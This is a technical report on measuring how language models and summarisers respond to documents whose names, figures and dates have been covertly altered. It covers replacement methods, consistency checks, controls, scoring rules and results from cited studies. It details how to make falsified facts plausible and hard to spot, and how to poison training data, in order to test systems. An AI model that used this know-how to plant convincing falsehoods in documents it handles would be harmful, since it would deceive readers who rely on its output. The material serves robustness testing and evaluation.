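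Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks*, avoid the single-token limit by drawing from lists of real names. They used more than 2,300 drug names and 9,800 disease names. Given a reference name k, their program draws candidate eⱼ with probability

pⱼ = h(k, eⱼ)ⁿ / Σᵢ h(k, eᵢ)ⁿ

Here h is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the two embeddings, and the tester chooses the exponent n. A negative n favours names close to k, zero gives every name the same chance, and a positive n favours distant names. Suppose the list contains only three drugs, at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4:

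| n | Drug at 0.1 | Drug at 0.2 | Drug at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 97% | 3% | 0.1% |
| −1 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 14% | 29% | 57% |

Xian and colleagues mostly settled on exponents from −30 to −5 and from 5 to 30. They replaced wrong options in multiple-choice medical questions, and k was the correct answer. For an altered document, k would be the original fact.

Close names work well in medical text because a doctor would notice an unrelated drug much sooner than a similar one. But a replacement can be so close that the text stays true. One of Xian and colleagues' successful replacements was "diabetes", in a question whose correct answer was type 2 diabetes. Changing "type 2 diabetes" to "diabetes" in a patient's letter would make the diagnosis less precise but not false.

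Another drawback of distant names is that the same few keep coming up. With large positive exponents, obscure substances such as n-acetylglucosamine dominated the successful attacks. Xian and colleagues measured this with the Gini-Simpson index, 1 − Σ qⱼ², where qⱼ is the share of replacements that use name j. The index is 0 if every replacement is the same and 0.99 if 100 names appear equally often. A tester should calculate it for the whole test set, because a test that uses one strange name 50 times mostly measures how the system reacts to that name.

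### Asking a language model for a replacement

A language model can suggest replacements for entities that aren't on any list, such as company names, job titles and court cases. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o for this, applying the rules on type, meaning and form already described. They also told it to keep the scale similar, so that a large city wouldn't become a village, and gave it examples such as replacing Albert Einstein with Isaac Newton. They used a moderate randomness setting (a temperature of 0.7) to allow some variety, and a fixed output format so that their program could store each original with its replacement.

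Their instructions gave the model an entity and its type but not the surrounding document, so the model had no way to check whether its suggestion already appeared in the text or contradicted another sentence. Supplying the whole passage should help, and the tester can then ask the model to list other statements that depend on the changed value. The model may still miss some of these statements or break a rule, so its answers need the same checks as randomly drawn replacements.

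The tester should save every pair, because the model may produce different replacements the next day. The published results should also include the method and its settings. Li and colleagues found different restoration rates with embedding noise and with model-written replacements, so a rate measured with one method is a poor guide to the rate with the other.

### Changing numbers

Lists and embeddings work less well for numbers. A random number from a bank can be absurdly large or small, and earlier work cited in *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) found that embeddings capture numerical size inconsistently. Simple arithmetic gives much better control over the size of the replacement.

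Aarnes and Setty use six rules to test whether models can verify claims that contain numbers. Three of the rules have a version that keeps the claim true. The table applies the rules to Halden Bank's fine of 2.4 million euros, except for the last, which works only on percentages.

| Rule | True version | False version |
|---|---|---|
| Numeration | Spell the number out: "two point four million" | Add 10%, then spell it out: "two point six four million" |
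| Approximation | Round it: "about 2.5 million" | Multiply by 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 or 1.5, then round: "about 3.5 million" |
| Range | Go 10% either side: "between 2.16 and 2.64 million" | Choose a range that excludes it: "between 3 and 4 million" |
| Random replacement | none | Use a random number with as many digits: "8.7 million" |
| Masking | none | Hide the characters: "### million" |
| Negative number | none | Add a minus sign: "−12%" |

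The true versions are useful controls. If a system fails when "2.4 million" becomes "two point four million", the format is the cause. Aarnes and Setty also checked every altered claim by hand and removed invalid ones. From 260 true claims they obtained 213 false ones by numeration, 188 by range and 170 by approximation, but only 51 by adding a minus sign.

**Scaling**, or multiplying by a chosen factor, is the best rule for measuring how large a change must be before a system detects it. Factors close to 1 cause problems, though. One model treated the gap between a claim of $330,000 and evidence of $300,000 as a minor discrepancy, as many people would. Rounding can also hide a small change. If a summariser rounds to the nearest half million, both 2.4 million and 2.64 million become "about 2.5 million", and nobody can tell whether the attack worked. The altered value should therefore still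 differ from the original after the heaviest rounding the summary is likely to use.

**Random values of the same length** preserve the layout of a table or sentence but often lose the style of the original number. In Aarnes and Setty's example, 100,000 becomes 423,823, which replaces a round figure with a suspiciously exact one. Keeping the same number of zeros at the end avoids this. The size of the change also varies widely between draws, so the tester should record the ratio of new to old for each item. Reversing two digits, as in 2.4 and 4.2, preserves length and style and looks like a typo if someone notices it.

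Rounded numbers and ranges are plausible replacements when the source already uses approximate figures. In an official notice that gives every amount to the cent, "about 3.5 million" would stand out.

Testers can leave masking out of this kind of test. It isn't substitution, because it puts no false value in the text, and a row of hash signs shows that someone has tampered with it.

**Sign changes** suit growth rates, temperatures and investment returns, but a fine of −12% of profit makes no sense. Aarnes and Setty restrict the rule to percentages because text about money, time or dates usually expresses a fall in words. In "profits rose by 3 million", the equivalent change is to replace "rose" with "fell".

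**Unit changes** are missing from the six rules, but they can cause large errors. Changing milligrams to micrograms divides a dose by 1,000, and changing "per month" to "per year" divides a payment rate by 12. The digits stay the same, so a scoring program has to compare each number together with its unit to detect the change. The tester should also check that the change makes a meaningful difference to the value. Replacing euros with dollars has little effect when the exchange rate is close to one, and replacing "5 miles" with "8 kilometres" leaves the distance almost the same.

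### Changing dates

A false date can change the order of events or leave it intact, and a test should include both kinds. Suppose the merger vote in the Halden Bank example took place on 10 March, six days after the fine. Moving the fine from 4 March to 8 March makes the date false but keeps the order. Moving it to 14 March puts the fine after the vote, so readers may conclude that shareholders voted without knowing about it. Moving one event toward another reverses their order when the shift is longer than the time between them.

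Before choosing a date shift, it helps to list all the dated events in the document, because words such as "before", "later" and "the following week" depend on their order, as do statements about causes. If the article says that the fine led some shareholders to vote against the merger, the fine can't be moved to 14 March if the vote took place before then. The tester should decide deliberately whether to rewrite such phrases to match the new date, because any contradiction gives the model a way to detect the change.

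Changing a date can change the day of the week, which is easy to overlook. Replacing 4 March 2026 with 14 March, for example, moves the announcement of a fine from a Wednesday to a Saturday, when few regulators announce fines. Shifting the date by seven or fourteen days keeps the same weekday.

Shifting years works well in biographies, histories and contracts. Changing a company's founding year from 1998 to 1989 also changes its age, its anniversaries and possibly whether its founder was an adult at the time. A shift of one or two years usually avoids such absurdities, while a larger one is more likely to conflict with what a reader knows or a model has learned about the period. Aarnes and Setty's approximation rule rounds dates to the nearest decade, which turns 1998 into "about 2000". The result is vague rather than clearly false, so the rule works better as a control than as an attack.

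### Choosing which mentions to change

Li and colleagues compare several ways of selecting the entities to alter:

- **All of them.** This gives an average over the whole document. It also creates a text full of errors, whereas a real attacker would make only a few changes.
- **Those central to the theme.** A language model summarises the original document, and the tester alters the entities that appear in that summary.
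- **Those in a particular position.** The head of the document is the first 25% of its tokens, the body is the middle 50%, and the tail is the last 25%.

When testing a summariser, altering only the facts central to the theme saves a lot of work, because the tester learns very little from an altered fact that the summary leaves out. When GPT-4o wrote both the replacements and the summaries, its summaries left out both the original and the new value for 78% of entities if Li and colleagues altered all of them, but for only 31% if they altered those central to the theme. The selection depends on which model writes the first summary. If the system under test also chooses the facts, the test will favour facts that system tends to keep, so a different model or a person should choose them.

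Position matters because models may give more weight to the start of a text. Its effect is hard to separate from that of importance, since news and encyclopaedia articles put their main facts first. A tester can measure position alone by moving the same sentence to different places in the document, provided it still makes sense there.

To imitate an attacker, the tester should change one fact per copy of the document, along with everything that depends on it. Making ten copies to test ten facts takes more work than changing all ten in one copy, but the tester can then tell which change caused each error, and nine other falsehoods can't make the model more likely to detect the one being tested.

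### Checking names and repeated mentions

Documents rarely use the same name every time. An article may call Halden Bank "Halden", "the bank", "the lender" or "HB", and a program that searches for the full name will miss most of these. If the program replaces "Halden Bank" with "Corven Bank", the altered text would say that the regulator fined Corven Bank and that Halden plans to appeal. Pronouns such as "she" may also no longer fit after a change of name. Ju and colleagues' procedure doesn't update pronouns or abbreviations.

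*On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (Yan, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) deals with part of this problem by replacing names piece by piece. Its program swaps each first name for another of the same gender and each surname for another surname, and it makes the same swaps throughout the text. If "Anna Berg" becomes "Laura Stone", a later "Berg" becomes "Stone", and "she" still fits the new name. The first names come from US records, and the program treats a name as female if it is more than twice as common among women as among men.

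In a hand check of 30 examples per type, the replacement step worked for 26 names of people, 29 of organisations and 29 of places. The samples are small, but they suggest that even a carefully built program will get a noticeable share of people's names wrong.

Yan and colleagues also change the name in the question, to test whether a model can still read a passage about someone unfamiliar. In an attack, the user's question stays the same. If the user asks how much the regulator fined Halden Bank and the document now mentions only Corven Bank, the correct response is that the document doesn't contain the answer. "Which bank did the regulator fine?" is a better question for this substitution.

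Facts near the beginning need the most attention. In Li and colleagues' texts, about 46% of the entities in the first quarter appeared more than once, compared with 11% in the middle half and none in the last quarter. Headlines, captions, tables and file names can also contain the original value. If one mention is left unchanged, a model that reports the original may have read it in the document, and the tester would wrongly record a restoration.

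Replacing too much is just as easy. A search for "12" also finds the "12" in "2012" and "120". If the search ignores capitals, replacing "US" with another country can also replace the word "us". Limiting the search to whole words solves the first problem and matching capitals solves the second, but neither would have prevented the White Sox error. To avoid that, the tester has to check whether each match refers to the same thing.

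A replacement can also be another name for the original. Replacing IBM with International Business Machines doesn't change the meaning, but a program that compares strings will treat them as different companies. Checking replacements against Wikidata's lists of alternative names catches many such cases. The scoring program will need the same lists, because a summary may use a name that the document doesn't.

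### Checking the arithmetic

In the Halden Bank sentence, a fine of 4.2 million requires a share of 21%. The tester could instead keep 12% and change the profit to 4.2 / 0.12 = 35 million. Changing the percentage is usually safer, because the profit is more likely to appear elsewhere in the article or in the bank's accounts.

Both the corrected and the uncorrected versions are worth testing, because only the uncorrected sentence contains an arithmetic contradiction. A system that detects only the uncorrected version offers little protection against an attacker who makes the numbers consistent. Testers should report which version they used.

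Some links between numbers are harder to see. Changing a fine can make the total at the bottom of a table wrong, or contradict a later paragraph that says the fine was "less than half" of another bank's. It can also make a phrase such as "the largest penalty this year" false, or true when it wasn't before. Before changing a number, the tester should list every sum, percentage, comparison and ranking that uses it. Each correction adds an edit, so a fact with many links is harder to attack convincingly.

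### Checking that the new value is false

Many questions have more than one right answer, so a random replacement will occasionally be correct, and a closely related one will be correct more often. For example, a regulator may have fined two banks on the same day, or an author may have been born in one town and grown up in another. If the altered statement is also true, a system that reports it hasn't been fooled.

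*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) compares random replacements with alternative answers that are also valid. The difference was small on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions. On SituatedQA, where the right answer depends on the time or place, the model gave the replacement answer more often when it was a valid alternative. A test that includes valid alternatives may therefore overstate how easily a system adopts falsehoods.

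The tester should compare the altered statement with the full original document and, for public facts, with at least one outside source. Specifying the time and place helps, because "the chief executive is Maria Lund" may be false today but true of last year. For invented companies such as Corven Bank, a quick search can establish that no real company has that name. This also matters if the altered documents are ever published, because any real bank with that name would be accused of breaking the law.

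### Reading the altered texts

Somebody still has to read the documents after these checks. A simple method is to mix 50 altered texts with 50 originals and ask people who haven't seen either set which were altered. Guessing would give about 50 correct answers out of 100, and a score from 40 to 60 is consistent with guessing. A score of 80 means that the replacements are too obvious to represent a careful attacker. The readers should know the subject, because someone who has never heard of the Chicago White Sox may not notice that "Amritsar White Sox" is wrong.

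Readers should also explain how they recognised the altered texts. If they repeatedly mention the same clue, such as odd place names or overly exact amounts, the tester can correct the rule that produced it and run it again. Dropping the bad items is quicker, but it changes what the test measures, because the remaining documents will tend to have short names and few linked numbers, which makes them the easiest to alter well. A tester who drops items should report how many and why, as Ju and colleagues did for their 75,546 rejected pairs.

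## Setting up the comparison and scoring the output

A tester checks the same fact under several conditions, changing one thing at a time, to separate the effect of a substitution from ordinary errors.

### Three runs for each fact

For the fine on Halden Bank, the runs are:

1. **No document.** The tester asks how much the regulator fined Halden Bank and supplies nothing else. A correct answer suggests that the model has the original fact as stored knowledge.
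2. **Original document.** The tester supplies the article with the fine of 2.4 million and asks for an answer or a summary. Any error here happened without an attack.
3. **Altered document.** The tester repeats the request with the fine changed to 4.2 million.

The two runs with a document differ only in the altered value, so any difference between their outputs comes from either that value or random variation in the model's output. Running each version several times shows how large the random variation is. In the run without a document, a summariser has nothing to summarise, so the tester has to ask it a direct question about the fact instead.

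Each run needs a new conversation, or the model may copy a value from an earlier run. Web search should be off unless it is part of the system under test, because a search can bring back the original fact. Running both halves of a pair on the same day also helps, since companies update their models without notice.

A model that answers correctly once without a document may have guessed. A tester can ask the question five times in different words and treat the fact as known if at least four answers are right. That threshold is arbitrary, so the tester should set it before seeing results.

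Few recent facts will pass a check that the model already knows them. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked models the same questions with and without a source text. Without one, GPT-4o correctly answered 62.8% of questions about Olympic records but only 8.8% (21 of 238) of questions about news from March 2024. At that rate, a tester who wants 300 known facts from the news would need to write roughly 3,400 questions.

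### Four outcomes

Each output from an altered document falls into one of four classes:

| | Output states the altered fact | Output doesn't state the altered fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Output states the original fact** | Both present | Restoration |
| **Output doesn't state the original fact** | Adoption | Neither present |

The label "both present" covers outputs that affect a reader very differently. In an example from Li and colleagues, the source calls Kilimanjaro the highest mountain in the world, and the output says that the highest is Everest, not Kilimanjaro. The output names both mountains, but the reader learns the truth. A summary that gives the fine as 2.4 million in one paragraph and 4.2 million in the next would get the same label but leave the reader confused. Testers should also record whether the output warns about the conflict.

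"Neither present" also covers several outcomes, because the model may have left the fact out, declined to answer or given a third value such as 3.4 million. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) separates some of these outcomes with six labels for answers: truth, planted falsehood, conflicting statements, abstention, another answer and an invalid response. A test of summaries also needs a label for omission.

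### Rates and their denominators

Four rates appear often in this research. "Prior" in the third one means the answer a model gives from stored knowledge.

- **Adoption rate** = adoptions ÷ all altered-document runs in a stated group
- **Context bias** = answers that use the document's false value ÷ cases where the document is wrong and the model's own answer is right
- **Prior bias** = answers that keep the model's own wrong value ÷ cases where the document is right and the model's own answer is wrong
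- **Suppression rate** = false claims that the model goes along with inside a task ÷ false claims that it corrects when it sees them alone

Context bias and prior bias come from ClashEval. They are best reported together, because a system that ignored every document would have a context bias of zero but be useless. The suppression rate comes from *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and requires an extra run in which the model sees only the false claim.

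Take an invented test with 400 pairs, in which the model knows the original fact in 300. With the altered document, those 300 pairs turn out as follows:

| Outcome | Pairs | Share of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 180 | 60% |
| Restoration | 75 | 25% |
| Both present | 15 | 5% |
| Neither present | 30 | 10% |

The adoption rate for known facts, which is also the context bias, is 60%. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 300) = 0.6 ± 0.055, or about 54.5% to 65.5%.

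That calculation treats the 300 pairs as independent. If they come from 30 documents with ten facts each, results from the same document will tend to be similar. If the correlation within a document is 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the interval widens to about 9.3 points either way.

The percentage depends on what the 180 adoptions are divided by. Dividing them by all 400 pairs gives 45%, which is misleading because the denominator includes the 100 unknown facts while the numerator leaves out any adoptions among them. If the model adopted 90 of those 100, the rate for the whole test would be 270 / 400 = 67.5%. Dividing the 180 by the 270 outputs that state at least one of the two values gives 66.7%.

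Which figure to use depends on the question. The 60% measures how often a false document overrides the model's prior knowledge, and the 67.5% measures how often the attack works across the whole test set. The 66.7% is useful for summaries, where many facts never appear in the output. A published rate should come with both counts so that readers can calculate the other rates.

The 100 unknown facts are also a check on the test itself. Restoration depends on stored knowledge, so several restorations in this group would suggest that the tester left an original mention in the document, forgot to turn off web search or misjudged which facts the model had stored.

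The other two rates, prior bias and suppression, need more counts. Suppose that, without a document, the model gave a wrong answer for 80 of the 100 unknown facts and declined to answer the other 20. If it keeps its wrong answer for 4 of those 80 after reading the original document, its prior bias is 5%. Suppose also that the model corrects 200 of the 300 altered claims when the tester shows it each claim alone. If it repeats 110 of those 200 without comment when it summarises the documents, its suppression rate is 55%.

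The score depends as much on the rule for counting a failure as on the denominator. Chen and colleagues put each false claim into up to ten different task requests and counted the correction as suppressed if the model fully went along with the claim in any of them. By that rule, GPT-5.1 suppressed 259 of the 289 corrections it had made in isolation (89.6%). A model with an independent 20% chance of giving in to each of ten requests would score almost the same (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%). The any-of-ten rule is suitable for testing against an attacker who can keep trying, but it overstates the risk to someone who asks once.

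### One model, three figures for context bias

ClashEval shows how easily denominators cause confusion. Its text gives a context bias of 15.7% for Claude Opus, one of six models tested, but its main results table gives 31.3% for what seems to be the same measure.

Wu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but their other results suggest a cause. For all six models, the context bias in an appendix table is half the rate in the main table, apart from rounding. Prior bias halves too, from 4.2% to 2.1% for Claude Opus. This would happen if they had pooled equal numbers of cases where only the model was right and cases where only the document was right, then divided by the total.

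The accuracy figures fit this explanation. Claude Opus kept its own answer in 58.5% of the cases where only that answer was right, and used the document in 90.1% of the cases where only the document was right. The average of the two rates is 74.3%, the accuracy the paper reports.

The 31.3% matches the paper's written definition, the probability that the model uses the document when its own answer was correct. The formula beside that definition counts every wrong answer, including those that don't come from the document. Claude Opus gave such answers in another 10.2% of the cases where its own answer was correct, so the formula would produce 41.5%.

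The choice of denominator matters when comparing models. According to the paper's discussion, GPT-4o overrode its own correct knowledge more than 60% of the time (60.8% in the main table). Comparing that with 15.7% for Claude Opus makes GPT-4o look almost four times as likely to adopt a false value, but it is about twice as likely when both rates use the same denominator.

Omissions can distort a rate even more. When Li and colleagues altered every entity using embedding noise, GPT-4o's summaries restored the original in 5.35% of cases and included neither the original nor the altered form in 83.34%. Among the entities that did appear, GPT-4o restored about 32% (5.35 / 16.66).

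### Why a text search miscounts

The cheapest way to score an output is to search it for the two values. Li and colleagues do this automatically and record a restoration when the original name is in the output and the altered one isn't. The method is fast and repeatable, but it goes wrong in both directions. In the table, a program searches for the exact strings "2.4 million" and "4.2 million":

| Output | Result of the search | Correct label |
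|---|---|---|
| "The fine was €4,200,000." | Neither | Adoption |
| "The regulator imposed a fine of about 4 million." | Neither | Adoption |
| "The fine was 14.2 million." | Adoption | Neither (third value) |
| "The bank, which the regulator fined, earned 4.2 million in fees." | Adoption | Neither (omission) |
| "The fine was 2.4 million, not 4.2 million." | Both | Both, with a correction |

An exact search also misses alternative names, such as IBM for International Business Machines, so some of the 83% in Li and colleagues' count may be names in another form.

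Tian and Rizoiu rejected text matching for their test about capital cities because a single answer can name both the true capital and the planted one. An answer can also repeat a false claim without its number. In their test with posts about Australian bushfires, a search for the planted figure would have missed eight of the 15 answers that repeated the false story.

A better program converts numbers to a standard form, so that "€4,200,000" and "4.2 million euros" become the same value and unit. It does the same with dates, looks up alternative names, and doesn't match digits that are part of a longer number. For rounded figures, it can check whether the original or the substituted value would round to the number in the output. These steps correct most format errors, but a person or another model still has to decide what each number refers to.

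Measuring the overall similarity of two texts doesn't reliably catch substitutions, because a summary with one wrong digit is almost identical to the correct one. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) used embeddings to group ten responses to the same request by meaning. One of their test sets contained financial texts with confusingly similar names and figures. In 99% of the cases in that set where the model had made something up, all ten responses fell into a single group. Either the model repeated its mistake or the embeddings couldn't separate summaries with different figures. Either way, a tester relying on similarity would have seen nothing wrong.

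### Checking a model used as a judge

A language model can act as a judge and label thousands of outputs. It should receive the original value, the altered value, the output and a definition of each label. Without the two values, it has to work out what is false, and may fail for the same reasons as the model under test.

Chen and colleagues gave their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, a description of the error in every claim, so it only had to check whether the response dealt with that error. This was particularly important because Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the eight models they tested. Using a judge from a company whose models aren't in the test is still safer.

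To validate a judge, at least two people should label a sample of outputs without seeing the judge's labels or knowing which document produced each output. The sample should include plenty of examples of every outcome, even the rare ones. Chen and colleagues used 200 responses. Their judge agreed with the human labels on 93.5% of them when the only classes were corrected and not corrected, and on 86.0% with four classes. Most of the disagreements were between responses that silently corrected a claim and responses that repeated it with some hedging. When two classes are often confused like this, a tester can rewrite their definitions or merge them.

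Raw agreement can look good by chance, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of outputs on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa can also mislead when one outcome is rare. Suppose two raters each find 3 adoptions in 100 outputs, and 2 of these are the same. They agree on 98 outputs, but they would be expected to agree on 94.2% by chance, so kappa is only 0.66. If each rater had labelled half the outputs as adoptions, the same 98% agreement would give a kappa of 0.96. Publishing the full table of agreements and disagreements avoids having to choose between percent agreement and kappa.

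A judge's mistakes also matter more when an outcome is rare. Suppose a judge recognises 95% of real adoptions and wrongly reports adoption in 5% of other outputs. If the true rate is 60%, the judge will report 59%, which is close enough. If the true rate is 2%, it will report 6.8%, and most of the adoptions it reports will be false alarms. People should therefore read every case that the judge assigns to a rare class.

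Even human raters apply some labels inconsistently. Tian and Rizoiu's two annotators agreed on the labels for 656 of 660 answers about capitals. In the bushfire test, however, they agreed on whether an answer was responsive to the question in only 126 of 240 cases, so Tian and Rizoiu reported no results that depended on that label.

### Controls for training experiments

An experiment that puts false statements into training data needs another comparison, because any further training changes a model. If a model gives worse answers after training on 1,000 false sentences, the cause may be the falsehoods or the extra training itself.

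Tian and Rizoiu separate these causes by training two copies of the same model. One copy reads that the capital of France is Berlin, and the other reads the same sentence with Paris. The number of sentences, their order and the training settings are identical. The change from the starting model then splits into two parts:

(false-trained − start) = (true-trained − start) + (false-trained − true-trained)

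Only the last term measures the effect of the falsehoods. In one of their experiments, a model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.39 points after training on false statements, but it was only 0.31 points lower than the score of the copy trained on true statements. Without that control, a tester would have attributed the whole drop to the false statements, when almost all of it came from the extra training.

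Even two models trained on the same true statements will sometimes give different answers, because training involves random choices. Tian and Rizoiu therefore train a second copy on the true statements with a different random seed. They measure how often answers differ between these two copies and subtract that rate from the rate at which answers differ between the copies trained on true and false statements.

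### How often errors occur without an attacker

The best-known published error rates for AI answers are high, but they cover more than wrong names and numbers. In a 2025 European Broadcasting Union study, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 chatbot answers about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% and major accuracy issues in 20%, according to Castanet's *AI chatbots make mistakes with news content nearly half of the time*. The 45% includes poor sourcing, so the 20% is the more relevant figure here. A Polish repetition of the study produced similar results, according to Markowska's (2026) *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*.

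The company Forum AI found a higher rate in May 2026. Nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI used its own AI model as the judge, so the figure depends on how accurately that model graded the answers. The figure also counts answers rather than individual facts, and a longer answer has more chances to contain an error.

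For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The answers were usually right, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, but some changed from day to day. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models gave the correct answer, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others.

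Gemini also gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. It subtracted the July arrivals (2,316) from the total up to 1 August (14,526), but did not subtract the arrivals on 1 August itself. The result looks as plausible as any number an attacker might choose.

ClashEval comes closer to what a tester needs, because Wu and colleagues also measured how often models answered correctly when the supplied passage was right. GPT-4o correctly answered 99.0% of questions about people's names and 97.1% about news figures, but only 86.3% about drug doses, so it got about one dose in seven wrong without any attack. The models date from 2024. GPT-4o also wrote the questions, so some of the errors may come from poor wording. Even so, the gap between names and doses suggests that a tester should measure the error rate separately for each type of fact.

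An ordinary mistake looks like an adoption only if it produces the exact altered value. A model that gets the amount of a fine wrong could write almost any number, so most ordinary mistakes will be scored as "neither present". A 20% error rate therefore doesn't mean that 20% of adoptions would have happened without the substitution.

The exceptions are values that a model is likely to produce without an attack. Several chatbots in Full Fact's test gave the weekly support payment for asylum seekers as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. A tester who used £8.86 as the altered fact would count some outdated answers like these as successful attacks. Reversed digits carry a similar risk, since a model could make the same mistake by itself.

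The runs with the original document measure this effect. In the invented test, if the altered value appears in 3 of the 300 original-document runs, the background rate is 1%, and the alteration accounts for about 59 of the 60 percentage points.

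## Testing a summariser on an altered document

A summariser can copy a false statement, correct it, or flag it by reporting it with a warning to the reader. A tester has to decide which of these counts as a pass before running the test, because the same summary can pass under one rule and fail under another.

### Copy, correct or flag

Li and colleagues argue that a summariser should copy the source's claims, so that readers can see the source's mistakes. If a RAG system silently changes what it retrieved, its answer also no longer matches its evidence. Copying also prevents errors by an outdated model, such as changing the new asylum support payment in a genuine article back to the old one.

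Chen and colleagues argue that models should correct the mistaken beliefs people bring to their requests. If a model could correct a mistake but doesn't, the mistake can pass into a thesis or a report. Correction matters even more against a substitution attack, because the attacker wants the model to reproduce the altered details faithfully.

Whether a summariser should silently correct a wrong figure depends on the document. Suppose a witness in a legal transcript says that Halden Bank's fine was 4.2 million, when it was 2.4 million. The opposing lawyer needs to see that mistake, and a silent correction would hide it. If an attacker changed the transcript after the hearing, the summariser still shouldn't correct the figure. Even if it has access to the size of the fine, it can't recover what the witness said from the altered transcript, so somebody has to compare the transcript with the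 court's record.

If a summary of a student essay, such as the one about Confucius, copies or flags a mistake, the teacher can see the mistake, but a silent correction gives the student credit for something they didn't write.

Chen and colleagues' argument is strongest for a news digest, whose readers want to know what happened and rarely open the articles. Copying the altered figure spreads the falsehood. Correcting it silently gives readers the right figure but doesn't warn them that the article is unreliable, which is a problem if the attacker also changed a fact the model can't correct.

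Flagging is the best response in all three cases because it gives the reader the document's statement and a reason to check it. But a model with old knowledge will flag true but recent facts, and readers who see many false warnings will start ignoring them. A one-sentence summary also has little room for a warning, and a program that extracts only the number from a summary will discard the warning. A sensible rule is to accept either a copy or a flag for transcripts and essays, and to require a flag for news when the model knows the original fact.

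In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that the right response depends on the request. A model should report a document's claims faithfully when someone asks what they are, but intervene when someone asks whether to drink bleach. A news digest doesn't fit neatly into either case, because its readers ask for a report and then treat it as fact.

### Labelling the summaries

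The four outcomes in the previous section don't distinguish a summary that flags a problem from one that is confused. Zahraei and colleagues use eight labels, which the table applies to an article that gives the fine as 4.2 million instead of 2.4 million. This report adds the examples and the last two columns for substitution tests.

| Label | Example | Does the reader learn what the article states? | Does the reader get a warning? |
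|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "The fine was 4.2 million." | Yes | No |
| Transparent disclaimer | "The fine was 4.2 million. [Note: this figure appears to be wrong.]" | Yes | Yes |
| Hedging | "The article claims the fine was 4.2 million." | Yes | Barely |
| Editorial labelling | "The article falsely puts the fine at 4.2 million." | Yes | Yes |
| Appended correction | "The fine was 4.2 million. However, it was actually 2.4 million." | Yes | Yes |
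| Reframing | "This fictional story describes a fine on a bank." | No | Yes, but a misleading one |
| Refusal | "I can't summarise this article." | No | Only that something is wrong |
| Silent inversion | "The fine was 2.4 million." | No | No |

Zahraei and colleagues count only the first two as faithful. That standard suits a transcript, but it groups an appended correction with a silent inversion, although only the correction alerts the reader. A tester who records the answers to both questions can apply either standard later.

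Labels from ordinary faithfulness tests may not work on an altered document. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), for example, defines its labels on the assumption that the document doesn't contradict knowledge of the world, but a substitution is meant to create that contradiction.

### How often models restore the original

Li and colleagues took 1,000 random texts from a collection of 3.2 million Wikipedia texts, in which more than half the material concerns entertainment, history or geography. They altered the named entities and gave the texts to eight models with the instruction "Summarize the given text."

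The table shows results for replacements produced with embedding noise, except in the final column, where GPT-4o wrote them. The last two columns leave out entities that the summary didn't mention.

| Model | Restored | Adopted | Both | Neither | Restored, of those mentioned | Same, GPT-4o's replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.88% | 29.70% | 0.91% | 67.51% | 6% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.84% | 17.51% | 0.77% | 78.88% | 13% | 6% |
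| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.78% | 17.95% | 1.10% | 76.17% | 20% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.81% | 11.42% | 0.52% | 85.25% | 19% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.35% | 10.66% | 0.65% | 83.34% | 32% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.88% | 10.57% | 1.36% | 82.19% | 33% | 12% |
| o1 | 3.88% | 11.03% | 0.84% | 84.24% | 25% | 10% |
| o4-mini | 7.65% | 10.01% | 0.93% | 81.41% | 41% | 14% |

Larger models generally restored more. The rate rose with each step up in size among the Llama models, and GPT-4o's rate was nearly double GPT-4o-mini's. Li and colleagues attribute this to larger models having more knowledge to draw on when correcting. Size doesn't fully explain the results, because o4-mini, a compact model, has the highest rate in the table. Both o4-mini and o1 are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Li and colleagues describe such models as more resistant to this behaviour, which fits o1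 but not o4-mini.

The replacement method made a bigger difference than model size. When GPT-4o wrote the replacements, its own restoration rate fell from 5.35% to 2.11%, and the gap between the Llama models almost disappeared. This is probably because the single-word replacements from embedding noise often look wrong, while GPT-4o's read naturally. The noise level hardly mattered. Tripling it raised GPT-4.1's restoration rate from 5.88% to 6.25%, which could be chance (p = 0.09).

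An attacker would choose the natural replacements, so those results better reflect the real risk. GPT-4o adopted 86% of the altered names that it mentioned. The texts came from Wikipedia, which is well covered in models' training data, and contained many errors, which could have helped a model detect the changes. The adoption rate would probably be higher for a single changed name in an obscure press release. OpenAI and Meta released all eight models in 2024 or 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

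The summaries left out most of the altered entities, which protected readers only by accident. Li and colleagues give no omission rates for the unaltered texts, so it's unclear whether the models sometimes dropped a name because it looked wrong. A tester can find out by comparing summaries of the two versions. If a fine appears in 70 of 100 summaries of the original article, but only 40 of 100 summaries of the altered one give any figure for it, the change probably made the model omit the fine more often.

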